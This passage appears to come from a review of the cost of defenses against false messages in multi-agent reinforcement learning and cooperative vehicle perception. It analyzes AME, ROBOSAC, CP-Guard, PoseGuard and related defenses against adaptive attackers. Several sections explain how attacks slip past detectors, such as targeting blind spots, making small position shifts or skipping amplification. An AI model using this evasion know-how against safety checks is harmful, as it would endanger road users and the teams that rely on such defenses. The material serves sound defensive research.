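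The table shows what each assumption requires of a receiver with eight messages when nobody is attacking. In the last column, each teammate has a 30% chance of knowing the fact, independently of the others.

| Assumed attackers | Largest k | Subsets without false messages | Votes needed for the certificate | Teammates who must know the fact | Chance that enough of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
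| 0 | 8 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 3 | 35 of 56 | 22 | 2 | 74% |
| 2 | 2 | 15 of 28 | 14 | 3 | 45% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 of 8 | 4 | 4 | 19% |

If developers prepare for three attackers and none appear, the chance that a useful fact can support a certified decision falls from 94% to 19%. Preparing for one attacker lowers it only to 74%.

The receiver needs still more agreement during an actual attack. Suppose two of the eight messages are false and three of the six honest ones report food to the east. Twelve of the 15 honest pairs include the report, but another 13 pairs contain at least one false message. If all 13 produce the action the attackers want, the attackers win by one vote. If a fourth honest teammate also reports the food, 14 honest pairs include the report and the attackers lose by one vote.

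A certified decision can also be a poor one. If only one teammate sends a useful message and the action it supports loses the vote 21 to 7, the winning action has well over the 14 votes needed for certification, even though the decision ignores that message.

### What the reward guarantee is worth

If every decision in an episode is certified, AME is guaranteed to earn at least the lowest reward its base policy could earn without an attack. The base policy is the network acting on k random messages at each step. The guarantee does not compare AME with an undefended agent.

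Suppose an undefended agent in FoodCollector scores −20 without an attack, while the base policy scores −35 on average and −60 in its worst episode. The certificate then guarantees a score of at least −60. Assuming more attackers usually lowers this minimum, because it requires a smaller k, which leaves the base policy with less information.

The lowest possible reward is also a very pessimistic measure. It covers episodes where the food starts far away and the random draw leaves out the informed teammate at every step. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating it by running the base policy during training, but a sample of episodes can easily miss the worst one, so the estimate will tend to be too high.

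For actions that consist of numbers, the median vote keeps each number within the range that honest subsets propose, but the action itself may be one that no honest subset proposed. The guarantee therefore subtracts a further loss:

reward under attack ≥ base policy's clean reward − (e_R + g · V_max · e_P) / (1 − g)

Here g is the discount, the factor that reduces a reward's value with each step of delay, and V_max is the largest total reward or penalty that any policy can expect. The term e_R is the largest difference that the choice of action within the honest range can make to the immediate reward. The term e_P is the largest difference that this choice can make to the probabilities of what happens next, summed over all outcomes, and it lies between 0 and 2.

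With a common discount of 0.99, if the choice never affects the immediate reward (e_R = 0) and barely affects what follows (e_P = 0.01), the guarantee allows a loss of 0.99 × V_max × 0.01 / 0.01, or 0.99 V_max. Even a policy that earned the highest possible reward would be guaranteed only 1% of it. In FoodCollector, where agents mostly collect penalties, the guaranteed minimum would usually be lower than the worst score an agent can get.

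The loss is so large because the bound divides by 1 − g, which multiplies every small difference by 100 to allow for differences that build up over a long episode. With a discount of 0.9, the loss would be only 0.09 V_max. But an e_P of 0.01 is optimistic for many tasks. In a simulation with exact physics, two different accelerations always lead to two different positions, so e_P is 2 even if the positions are a millimeter apart. The loss at a discount of 0.99 is then 198 V_max. For continuous actions, this bound guarantees almost nothing, so the case for AME rests on its test results.

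### Are worst-case budgets too cautious?

AME often performed well in tests where its guarantee did not apply. With three attackers and k = 2, only 10 of the 28 pairs contain no false messages, yet AME still earned more than undefended agents and agents trained under attack. In the digit task, it classified well even when six of the eight messages were random, which leaves only one honest pair.

Sun and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it uses only some of the pairs. In its most extreme form, the agent acts on one random pair without a vote. With two attackers, that pair contains a false message 46% of the time. The agent still earned much more reward in FoodCollector than an undefended agent under the same attack.

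They explain such results by noting that the certificate covers attackers who coordinate every vote they can influence, while real attackers rarely know the receiver's policy or the environment well enough to do so. If that is right, developers who fear two attackers could set the budget for one. With eight messages, each vote could then use three messages instead of two, and the team would need only two informed teammates instead of three.

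These results would be more convincing if the attacks had been stronger. Random messages do not push the receiver toward any particular harmful action, so their votes tend to scatter. In the digit task, even the undefended classifier handled a few of them moderately well. The test with three attackers is better evidence because they were trained with reinforcement learning to lower the receiver's reward, but a better-trained attacker might do more damage. Outperforming an undefended agent is also weak evidence under strong attacks, because that agent sometimes did worse than one without messages.

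A defense can work well against one attack and poorly against another, as ROBOSAC did. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attacks caused many false detections, and ROBOSAC caught most of the attacks. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which presents a rival defense, tested ROBOSAC against attackers who targeted only one to three objects. With its usual threshold of 0.3, ROBOSAC detected between 1% and 3% of these attacks, and its false-alarm rate during them was about the same.

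More suspicious defenses did not solve the problem. In one set of those tests, the defenses LUCIA and MATE detected 24% to 29% of the attacks, with false-alarm rates of 22% to 28%, which is about as good as guessing. Both also raised false alarms in more than a fifth of cases before the attack began.

The tests of AME therefore support a lower budget against faulty hardware and careless attackers, whose false messages are unlikely to point to the same harmful action. They provide only weak support for a lower budget when an attacker has the time and motive to study how the receiver votes.

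### When the real number is higher than expected

A ROBOSAC receiver that expects too few attackers tries to find groups of honest teammates that are too large. Li and colleagues calculate the group size s from the assumed attacker share a, the sampling budget B and the desired probability p of finding an honest group:

s = ln(1 − (1−p)^(1/B)) / ln(1 − a), rounded down

With a budget of seven tries and p = 0.99, an assumed attacker share of 20% gives groups of three. The next table shows what happens to a receiver with five teammates if it keeps this group size while the real number of attackers varies. The values are for an agreement check that accepts every honest group and rejects all others.

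| Real attackers among five teammates | Chance that a random group of three is honest | Chance of finding one within seven tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 40% | 97% |
| 2 | 10% | 52% |
| 3 or 4 | 0% | 0% |

If there is one more attacker than expected, the receiver falls back on its own sensors in almost half of all frames. With three attackers, it always works alone, even though two teammates are honest and it would have found them by searching for a smaller group. Failed searches also take the most time, because the receiver uses all seven tries, which takes slightly longer than a frame lasts on Li and colleagues' hardware.

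If the receiver had assumed two attackers, the formula would have given groups of one. The receiver would then find an honest teammate in more than 99% of frames with two real attackers and in 97% with three. When nobody was attacking, it would ignore four honest teammates. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of MADE, however, the first of three honest teammates provided almost two thirds of the gain from sharing. If that holds here, assuming one attacker too many probably hurts the team less than assuming one too few.

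Developers can still be too cautious. If they assume a 60% share of attackers, the formula rounds the group size down to zero. Seven tries would give the receiver a 97% chance of finding one honest teammate, but this is below the required 99%, so the receiver does not try at all. Accepting 97% or allowing ten tries would solve this.

In small teams, the formula itself has the same effect as assuming too few attackers. It gives the chance of drawing an honest group as (1 − a)^s, as if the receiver could draw the same teammate twice. With two attackers among five teammates, the formula gives 22% for a group of three, but the true chance is 10%. In their tests, Li and colleagues allowed 19 tries for this case, which by the formula should have been enough in 99% of frames. The receiver found an honest group in only 86%, as exact counting predicts.

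If ROBOSAC assumes too few attackers, it fails safely as long as its agreement check works, because the receiver loses its teammates' help but takes in no false data. AME has no such fallback, so if three attackers appear when k is 2, 18 of the 28 message pairs include at least one of theirs, and the receiver still acts on the winning vote.

Hu and colleagues criticize ROBOSAC for needing to know the share of attackers, which is usually unknown, but only its basic version needs this. Their own defense, CP-Guard, doesn't need the share either, but their tests showed that a poorly chosen similarity threshold has much the same consequences as assuming the wrong share.

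### Does every defense have to lose something?

A result from distributed optimization suggests that some loss is unavoidable. In distributed optimization, agents with private cost functions exchange messages to find the value that minimizes their average cost. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves that if a method always finds the best value when every agent is honest, a single attacker can steer the method to any value the attacker chooses without being caught.

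The proof works by imitation. Suppose five agents want to agree on a meeting point along a road, and each agent's cost is the squared distance from the point it prefers. The best meeting point is then the average of the five preferences. If four agents prefer 0 and the fifth claims to prefer 50, the team meets at 10. An attacker who wants the team at 20 can claim to prefer 100. The others cannot detect the lie, because an honest agent could have had that preference, and the method would then have been right to choose 20. (The theorem requires costs that stop getting steeper at some distance, but that distance can be large enough for this example.)

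A method that resists this attacker must therefore miss the best value in some cases where everyone is honest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) calls this "a loss in optimality".

Sundaram and Gharesifard propose a filter in which each agent, at every step, discards up to F of the values above its own and up to F of those below, where F is the assumed number of attackers among the agents it hears from. The agent then averages the remaining values with its own and takes a small step toward its own preference. If the network has enough connections, all honest agents end up between the lowest and highest honest preference, whatever the attackers do.

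Now suppose that all five agents on the road are honest, everyone hears everyone else, and F is 1. Each agent starts at its preferred point. The four agents at 0 discard the fifth agent's value as too high and stay where they are, and the fifth gradually joins them. The total cost at 0 is 2,500, compared with 2,000 at the best point, 10. Guarding against one attacker when there are none therefore raises the team's cost by 25%. If the preferences had been 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the filter could not have put the team more than one unit from the best point.

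The same ambiguity explains AME's rule that more than C teammates must know a fact. Two attackers can falsely report food to the east using exactly the messages that two honest agents would send after seeing it. A receiver that has only the messages must respond the same way in both cases, so it either believes the false report or ignores the true one. When C + 1 teammates report the same fact, at least one of them must be honest.

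The theorem does not establish how much a defended team must lose. It assumes honest agents can have almost any preference, so no claim looks impossible. Real teams often have other information to check reports against. In InventoryManager, every honest distributor samples the same demand, so an extreme report is suspicious. In FoodCollector, the receiver can check a report by going to look, and a false one then causes only a detour.

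## Does the cost grow or shrink as the team gets larger?

If the number of attackers stays the same, a larger team can use a larger share of its honest messages, because honest messages increasingly outnumber false ones. If the number of attackers grows in proportion to the team, AME and ROBOSAC can use only a few messages at a time, and most messages from additional teammates go unused.

The threat determines which case applies. Hijacking each channel takes effort, as Sun and colleagues point out, so a deliberate attacker may control only two or three agents, however large the team is. But if every agent has a 5% chance of a broken sensor, doubling the team size doubles the average number of broken sensors. A software flaw that all the agents share could also give an attacker access to a large part of the team.

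### How much each AME vote can use

AME's guarantee needs more than half of the message subsets to be free of false messages, which limits the subset size k. Suppose each subset contains a fraction f of the messages. In a large team, it misses one particular attacker with probability 1 − f, and all C attackers with probability of about (1 − f)^C. This has to exceed one half, so:

f < 1 − 2^(−1/C)

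With one attacker, k can be up to 50% of the messages the receiver gets. The limit falls to 29% with two attackers and 21% with three. With two attackers, k can therefore be 2 when the receiver gets 8 messages and 29 when it gets 100.

Now suppose that attackers make up a fixed share a of the teammates. Each message in a subset is honest with probability of about 1 − a, so all k are honest with probability (1 − a)^k. The condition becomes:

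k < ln 2 / −ln(1 − a)

This limit on messages per vote does not depend on team size. At an attacker share of 20%, the limit is 3.1, and exact counting allows a vote to use 2 messages out of 20 or 3 out of 100. At 10%, no team can use more than six messages per vote. Above about 29%, each vote can use only one message.

The next table applies both cases to a fact that only some teammates know. The fourth column gives the number of teammates who must know the fact for it to appear in most subsets. The last two columns give the chance that at least that many teammates know it when nobody is attacking, if each teammate has a 30% or 10% chance of knowing it.

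| Messages received | Assumed attackers | Largest k | Teammates who must know the fact | Chance at 30% | Chance at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 7% |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 96% | 32% |
| 100 | 2 | 29 | 3 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 58% | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 3 | 21 | 98% | under 0.1% |

If the assumed number of attackers is fixed at two, three informed teammates are always enough to get a fact through, and a large team almost always has them. If it is set at 20% of the team, the number of informed teammates needed grows with team size. In the largest team, a fact nearly always gets through when 30% of teammates know it, but almost never when only 10% do.

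In either case, most subsets miss a fact that only one teammate knows. Whether more agents would help in FoodCollector therefore depends on whether the field grows with the team. If the field stays the same size, more agents will pass near any given piece of food. If it grows, the number of agents near the food stays about the same, but they make up a smaller share of the team.

### Voting on a sample of the subsets

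The number of subsets also grows quickly. The nine-agent team has 28 pairs to vote on, but 20 messages with k = 5 form 15,504 subsets, and 100 messages with k = 29 form about 10^25. Large teams therefore need the version of AME that votes on a random sample of the subsets. Its guarantee holds at each step only with some probability, which rises with the sample size.

With 20 messages, two attackers and k = 5, 55% of subsets contain no false messages. Clean subsets form a majority in a sample of 100 about 83% of the time, and in a sample of 1,000 more than 99.9% of the time. Over an episode of 200 steps, there is still about a 6% chance that at least one sample of 1,000 lacks a clean majority.

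With k = 3, 72% of the subsets are clean, and a sample of 100 is almost always enough. A team that samples subsets to save computation therefore has a reason to choose a smaller k than the condition allows, but each vote then uses less information from honest teammates.

Sun and colleagues also suggest removing suspected attackers before the vote. In their example of 30 agents with three attackers, the largest k is 5, and it rises to 8 if the receiver first drops one attacker. But if the receiver drops an honest teammate instead and still raises k to 8, only 35% of the subsets are clean.

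### ROBOSAC uses the same few helpers

Team size is also missing from the formula that Li and colleagues use to set ROBOSAC's group size. With seven tries, a 20% attacker share and 99% confidence, it gives three helpers for every team. A receiver with five teammates then uses three of its four honest ones, a receiver with ten uses three of eight, and a receiver with twenty uses three of sixteen. A second formula gives the number of tries B that a receiver needs to find s helpers with probability p at an attacker share of a:

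B = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1−a)^s), rounded up

More tries help only slowly, because at an attacker share of 20% each additional helper eventually multiplies the required number by about 1.25.

Both formulas overestimate the chance of drawing an honest group because they allow the same teammate to be drawn twice. With five teammates and one attacker, only one of the five possible groups of four is honest, so the chance is 20%. The formula gives 41%, which would make nine tries enough for 99% confidence.

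In Li and colleagues' own test, the receiver needed 4.89 tries on average and succeeded within nine tries in 89% of frames, close to the 5 tries and 87% predicted by exact counting. Reaching 99% would take 21 tries.

The error is small when a receiver selects only a few helpers from a large team. For three helpers from twenty teammates, the exact chance per try is 49% and the formula gives 51%. The error becomes very large when the receiver tries to keep every honest teammate, as the next table shows for an attacker share of 20%. The times in the table assume 27 milliseconds per try.

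| Teammates | Honest teammates to keep | Average tries, formula | Average tries, exact | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.14 seconds |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 45 | 1.2 seconds |
| 20 | 16 | 36 | 4,845 | 131 seconds |

A frame allows only about seven tries. The times may also be too low for the larger teams, because a check can take longer in a bigger group. In the *CP-uniGuard* tests, a ROBOSAC group check took 1.02 seconds with three agents and 1.62 seconds with five.

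A receiver whose teammates never change has to search only once, so a 1.2-second search would be acceptable. A 131-second search would be much less useful on a road, where cars soon go separate ways.

The receiver could avoid some of these tries by skipping groups it has already rejected. It must have redrawn such groups in Li and colleagues' test, because one frame took 19 tries even though only five groups of four exist. Skipping repeats would lower the average from 5 tries to 3 with five teammates. In larger teams it would only roughly halve the average, to 23 tries with ten teammates and 2,423 with twenty.

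### Other ways to find the honest teammates

A receiver can also test its teammates one at a time, as MADE does. Twenty teammates require only twenty tests, or about half a second at 27 milliseconds each, although Li and colleagues dismiss this approach as "not scalable". Half a second is too slow for a single frame, but it is far faster than drawing random groups, as ROBOSAC does, until one contains all sixteen honest teammates. ROBOSAC is faster only if the receiver accepts help from just a few teammates.

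*CP-uniGuard* checks teammates in groups and repeatedly splits any group that fails. With one attacker, the receiver needs about 8 checks for 16 teammates and about 12 for 64. The method works well when the number of attackers stays small.

The savings shrink when attackers are a fixed share of the team. With four attackers among 20 teammates, there are 4,845 possible sets of attackers. Each check has two outcomes, so a method that must always identify the right set needs at least 13 checks, even if every check is accurate. Li and colleagues' hardware allows fewer than that per frame. With 20 attackers among 100 teammates, the minimum is 69 checks.

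*CP-uniGuard* reports that its number of checks rises with team size, quickly at first and then more slowly, and stays far below the number of agents. But in the five-teammate setup taken from Li and colleagues, it averages 6.7 checks, which is more than testing each teammate once. For n agents with m attackers, its proven upper limit is 2m·log₂(n) + n − m checks, with the logarithm rounded up. This is never lower than n, so the limit doesn't establish that the method needs fewer checks than testing each agent once.

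More checks also create more opportunities for error. *CP-uniGuard* bounds the chance of a mistaken classification by the combined error rate of a single check times m·log₂(n), again rounded up. It claims that a combined rate below 1% keeps the total below about 2% for 100 agents with ten attackers, but the formula gives a bound of 0.01 × 10 × 7, or 70%. The real error rate may be much lower, but the proof does not rule out frequent mistakes in a team of that size.

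PRBI, the defense of Yu and colleagues, spreads its search for attackers over many frames. It records which vehicles were in groups that passed its checks, and it normally makes two checks per frame regardless of team size, so a larger team has to wait longer. With five vehicles, PRBI settled on a set of attackers after two to four frames on average. With a fixed share of attackers, its estimate of their number took about 100 frames to settle for 15 vehicles (20 seconds at five frames per second) and up to 500 frames for 20 vehicles (100 seconds).

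Until then, the receiver uses only vehicles that have been in a group that passed. If it splits the team at random, the chance that a group has no attackers is about 2^(−C) for C attackers, which is 1 in 8 for three attackers and 1 in 256 for eight. Honest vehicles in a large team may therefore go unused for a long time. Yu and colleagues' convergence test tracks the estimated number of attackers, so it does not measure how much accuracy the receiver loses while it waits.

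### What the unused teammates would have added

Ignoring 13 of 16 honest teammates may lower average precision only slightly if they mostly see the same things. In Li and colleagues' scene, the first three helpers raised average precision by 14.5 points and the next two added only 3.3. If each further helper added less than the one before, a defended car that used three of them would still get most of the benefit. The clean cost would rise as the team grew, but only because the undefended car improved.

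But that scene is a single intersection, where the cars' views overlap heavily. The views of cars spread along a road would overlap less, and ROBOSAC might pick three cars that are too far away to help.

The average also doesn't show that the receiver is more likely to miss an object only one teammate can see as the team grows. Suppose only one honest teammate sees a pedestrian, and the receiver finds an honest group of three. The group includes that teammate 75% of the time with four honest teammates, 38% with eight and 19% with sixteen. If a quarter of the honest teammates see the pedestrian, the chance that the group includes at least one of them falls much less, to 64% with eight and 61% with sixteen, and it stays above 57% however large the team gets.

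AME can also waste several overlapping reports. Suppose each distributor in a larger InventoryManager team receives 100 honest reports and, as before, the noise is Gaussian and the network averages its inputs. With two assumed attackers, each vote averages 30 samples, including the distributor's own. The final estimate is about as accurate as a plain average of 95 of the 101 available samples.

With 20 assumed attackers, each vote averages only four samples, so the distributor's own sample always has a weight of one quarter. The result is about as accurate as an average of 15 samples. With k = 3, even an unlimited number of reports could not make it more accurate than an average of 16. The loss of reward would again be smaller than these figures suggest.

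### Team sizes in published tests

Most tests of these defenses used five to ten agents. None of the three studies that introduced AME, ROBOSAC and PRBI measured the clean cost at different team sizes on the same task. The scaling results above therefore come from the mathematics of the defenses, and nobody has yet confirmed them with measured rewards.

Two papers from 2026 tested larger teams, made up of language models that exchange text. *SAIGuard* (2026) presents a defense that simulates the effects of messages before agents act on them. It had the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared in teams of 20, 50 and 80 agents. This rate does not measure how many honest messages the defense blocked, and a defense that blocked every message would also have a low rate. The agents were connected in chains, trees or stars. An agent in a chain has at most two neighbors however long the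 chain is, so these results may not apply to teams in which every agent talks to every other agent.

*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to measuring performance at different team sizes. Its method learns which agents should communicate with which from training questions chosen for how much they help. The test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and a third of the agents were attackers. Accuracy was 78.1% with 10 agents and 80.9% with 20, compared with 77.3% and 78.4% when the training questions were chosen at random.

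The larger team did slightly better even though the attacker share stayed the same. Exam questions suit a large team because several agents may know the same answer. But the averages for the chosen questions come from only 11 runs with 10 agents and 5 runs with 20. Every run was under attack, so the results don't show how much the defense reduces performance when there is no attack. Choosing the questions took 2.8 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) with 10 agents and 13 million with 20.

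## Do the tests include clean baselines and attackers who know the defense?

Few published tests include both clean baselines and attackers who know the defense. Of seven main papers that introduced these defenses, only the one on MADE gives every clean baseline score. The papers on AME and R-MACRL have the clearest tests with attackers that learn against the defense. The two gaps are connected, because a defense that faces only crude attacks can use a loose check, which rarely rejects an honest message.

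### Why weak attacks make a defense look cheap

Suppose a receiver scores each message by how much it changes the result, and rejects any message that scores above a threshold. Honest messages score 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and crude attacks score around 40. A threshold of 25 catches almost every attack and rejects almost no honest messages, so the team loses almost no performance when there is no attack.

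If attackers learn to make smaller changes, their messages might score 16 on average, with the same spread as honest messages. The old threshold would miss nearly all of them. To catch 90%, developers would have to lower it to about 12.2, and the receiver would then reject 24% of honest messages. With five honest teammates and independent errors, it would reject at least one honest message in about three quarters of all rounds. The performance loss measured without attackers at the old threshold was accurate, but it applies only to a defense against crude attacks.

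ROBOSAC, MADE and CP-Guard all compare a score with a threshold, so this applies to each of them. AME, the subset vote, has no such threshold. How much performance it loses when there are no attackers depends on the subset size, which developers choose according to the number of attackers they expect. A subtle false message appears in no more subsets than a crude one. A team that uses AME therefore loses some performance even without an attack, in exchange for protection against the worst messages an attacker could send. If researchers test only with crude attacks, AME will seem to lose a lot of performance compared with a defense that has a loose threshold.

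### Attackers that learn against the defense

Sun and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to minimize one receiver's reward. They report that AME earned more reward than the alternatives under both adaptive and non-adaptive attackers. A trained attacker may not be the strongest possible, so the receiver's reward against it is an upper limit on the receiver's worst-case reward. AME's certificate provides a lower limit, though a very low one when actions consist of numbers. Defenses without a certificate have only the upper limit. Sun and colleagues object that earlier defenses, including R-MACRL's learned filter, "are not guaranteed to be robust, especially under adaptive attacks".

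Xue and colleagues had already found this weakness in their own filter. They trained an attacker against an undefended team, then trained the filter against that attacker. They then froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it. In one task, a version of Predator Prey, three predators hunt six prey and communicate through CommNet. The first attack cut the team's return (its total reward) by 40%, or by 33% when failed catches were penalized. The filter brought the return back close to its original level. After the attacker retrained, the return fell again, by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it. Win rates in StarCraft also fell when the attacker retrained.

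Because of these drops, R-MACRL trains a mix of filters against a growing population of attackers. The next table compares the mix's expected return with the return of a single filter trained in the ordinary way. NDQ is a communication method that keeps messages short.

| Task | Single filter | R-MACRL's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, no penalty (CommNet) | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| Predator Prey, with penalty (CommNet) | 31.91 | 35.38 |
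| Traffic Junction, easy (TarMAC) | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| Traffic Junction, hard (TarMAC) | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| StarCraft, three banelings (NDQ) | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| StarCraft, one overseer and two roaches (NDQ) | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mix does better in all six tasks, by 11% in one version of Predator Prey and by 2% in the other. But the table compares two defenses and does not give the return before and after an adaptive attack. Xue and colleagues also do not report how the finished mix performs against a new attacker trained against it, the test that revealed the single filter's weakness.

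The returns are also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. In the version with a penalty, Xue and colleagues stopped training the first attacker when the return fell to 20, which they call a 33% drop, so the undefended team must have scored about 30 without an attack. Both defenses in the table score more than that, supposedly while under attack. The two experiments may measure return differently, or the attackers in the second may have been weak.

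R-MACRL's tests also lack a run with the filter on and no attacker. In the easy version of Traffic Junction, where cars must cross an intersection without colliding, TarMAC succeeded 99.9% of the time without an attack, 87.2% under attack and 96.4% under attack with the filter. Without the missing run, it is unclear whether the remaining gap of 3.5 points comes from false messages that the filter missed or repaired badly, or from honest messages that it altered.

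Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC, which weights messages by reliability, on kinds of attack that its scoring network had not met in training. Good results on these attacks are evidence that the network learned more than the quirks of its training attacks. But an unfamiliar attack is not necessarily designed to get around the defense. ADMAC calculates a message's influence by multiplying its support for an action by its reliability score. Suppose one false message has a support of 4 for a harmful action and a reliability score of 0.1, while a milder one has a support of 2 and a score of 0.8. Their influences are 0.4 and 1.6. An attacker that ignores the score would choose the first message, and testing against that attacker would make ADMAC look safer than it is. To defend against the second message, the network would have to give lower scores to messages that look reasonable, many of which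 are honest.

### How much the choice of attack matters

The same team can look robust or vulnerable depending on which attack researchers choose. Standen and colleagues measured this in undefended teams, including one that controls up to 20 cars in a large version of Traffic Junction. Without an attack, that team's reward was −28.2. An attack that tried only to change a car's action, in roughly half of all steps, lowered the reward to about −31. Attacks that had the same limit on how far they could alter a message, but steered the car toward harmful actions, lowered it to between −211 and −228.

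Researchers who tried only the first attack might conclude that the team hardly needed a defense. They would not have noticed the problem by counting how often the attack worked either, because one attack in this task changed the car's action at every step it targeted, yet the reward stayed at about −29.

Standen and colleagues also let the attacker estimate which message most influences the receiver and alter that one. Choosing messages this way was at least about as damaging as choosing at random in 29 of 30 scenarios. In one comparison at the highest attack frequency, on a version of Predator Prey with diagonal moves, the strongest attack on randomly chosen messages lowered the reward from 35.6 to 20.8, while attacking the most influential messages lowered it to 17.1. Their complete attack, which also chooses the receiver and the moment, did the most damage in half the scenarios, improving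 on the other attacks by 42% on average in those scenarios.

The results were much weaker against RIAL, a method in which agents choose each message from a small fixed set. Some attacks raised the team's reward, presumably because the agents had not learned the best behavior and the attacks pushed them toward something better.

None of these teams had a defense, so the experiments do not measure how well one would work. They do suggest which messages an informed attacker would target. If attackers prefer the messages that influence the receiver most, a defense has to screen those especially strictly, and they are often the honest messages that the team needs most.

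### New attacks on shared perception

In 2023, Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC against attacks that did not try to pass its agreement check, a limit they acknowledge. Newer attacks are harder to catch. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), Tao, Hu and colleagues tested a new attack on ROBOSAC, CP-Guard, GCP and CAD. GCP checks whether detections stay consistent across space and time. In CAD, vehicles also share maps of which areas are free, occupied or unknown, and look for contradictions. Several members of the group had helped develop CP-Guard and GCP.

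The tests used simulated scenes with three to five vehicles. The table gives the percentage of single-frame attacks that each defense stopped. The older targeted attack dates from 2024.

| Attack | Change in average precision, no defense | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic untargeted | −62.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Untargeted, aimed at blind spots | −16.7 | 23.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 90.5 |
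| Older, adds a false car | −1.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 |
| New, adds a false car | −1.8 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Older, hides a real car | −3.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 |
| New, hides a real car | −4.2 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 |

All four defenses stopped every basic untargeted attack, which does by far the most damage to average precision. ROBOSAC, CP-Guard and GCP stopped only 23% to 37% of the untargeted attacks that concentrate on the receiver's blind spots, and 12% to 21% of the targeted attacks that added or hid a single car. These three defenses rejected few honest teammates, with false-alarm rates of 0.9% to 2.8% in these tests, but their checks were too loose to catch most targeted attacks.

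The new attack uses no knowledge of ROBOSAC, CP-Guard or GCP, and overall it does no better against them than the older attack. These three defenses already failed against attacks that were not adapted to them. The test against CAD does measure adaptation, because the new attack uses CAD's required maps to find the areas that honest vehicles cannot see. When the attack adds a false car, CAD's success rate drops from 83.5% to 32.0%.

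That drop may overstate the difference. In the same table, the share of malicious messages that CAD flagged fell only from 71.2% to 58.7%. Tao and colleagues do not explain how CAD can flag more than half of the malicious messages but stop less than a third of the attacks. CAD stopped more attacks when more honest vehicles were in the scene, 15% with one and 36% with three.

If the attack messages CAD misses look no more suspicious than honest ones, a stricter threshold would catch more of them only by raising false alarms too. When false cars stayed in view over several frames, CAD flagged 52.5% of the new attack's messages at a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. To raise detection to 80%, it would have to flag 58% of the attack messages it missed, and it would also flag 58% of the honest messages it had passed. The false-alarm rate would rise to about 58%. For the older attack, the same calculation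 gives a false-alarm rate of about 23%.

The supposition also predicts an area under the curve of 0.76 for CAD against the new attack, close to the 0.77 that Tao and colleagues report. This area is the chance that a malicious message looks more suspicious than an honest one. So in this test, adapting the attack more than doubled the false alarms CAD would raise for the same protection.

Tao and colleagues suggest other countermeasures, such as adding noise to shared data or sharing views at random, so that attackers learn less about what each vehicle can see. They expect these to make shared perception less accurate but did not measure by how much.

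### Small shifts of nearby cars

An attacker can also shift a car's apparent position slightly without changing the number of cars. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* presents an attack that moves a nearby car by half a meter to two meters in the receiver's view. The false position overlaps the real one, so most checks treat it as an ordinary measurement error.

The paper compares defenses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where flagging messages at random would catch 5% of attacks. ROBOSAC and MATE caught no more than that. The table gives results for other defenses, including PoseGuard, which the paper proposes. PoseGuard compares what the vehicles report about each important object, so the rest of the scene does not hide a small change. A shift succeeds if the detected car overlaps the attacker's chosen position by more than half. All figures are percentages.

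| Data and attack | Shift succeeds | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, amplified | 75.0 | 50.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 96.0 |
| Simulated, not amplified | 41.7 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Real roads, amplified | 76.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Real roads, not amplified | 58.0 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

LUCIA and MADE were barely better than guessing. CAD caught half of the amplified attacks in simulation, but only 4.6% when the shift was under half a meter. It did worse on real roads because its maps there were less exact and often disagreed even when nobody was attacking. A threshold that works in simulation would therefore cause more false alarms on a real road, which would raise the clean cost.

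PoseGuard detects most attacks that amplify the false signal but misses most that don't. In simulation, amplified attacks succeed 75.0% of the time and go undetected 4.0% of the time. Without amplification, attacks succeed only 41.7% of the time but go undetected 90.7% of the time. If success and detection are independent, an attack succeeds without an alarm about 3% of the time with amplification and 38% without it. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard would therefore skip amplification and accept the lower success rate. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* describes the attacker's trade-off between moving the car reliably and staying hidden, but its headline detection rates come from amplified attacks.

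These shifts are small, but they can change how a car drives. In simulated driving, making a neighboring car appear to drift toward the receiver's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. Hiding a neighboring car's real approach raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases. The paper doesn't specify what a car should do after PoseGuard raises an alarm, so we can't yet measure how much PoseGuard reduces performance when there is no attack.

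### Are such attackers realistic?

Researchers have reasons for testing weaker attackers. Xue and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, which has no access to the inner workings of the team's networks, because they consider full knowledge unrealistic in many situations. Sun and colleagues have similar doubts. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning also take substantial resources to build.

However, a black-box attacker can still adapt. The attacker that broke Xue and colleagues' filter learned from the team's rewards, without access to the filter's internals. It needed many episodes against the defended team, which may be hard to get against a private fleet of warehouse robots and much easier if anyone can buy the product and run it in a simulator.

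The case for assuming an ignorant attacker is weaker for cars. Tao and colleagues expect manufacturers to install the same perception network in every car, because the cars must be able to read one another's feature maps. Anyone who broke into one car would then have a copy of the network. Even using different networks may not help much. In one test in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, an attack prepared on one type of network succeeded 87.5% of the time against another type, compared with 73.3% against the type it was prepared on, because a shared format connected the two.

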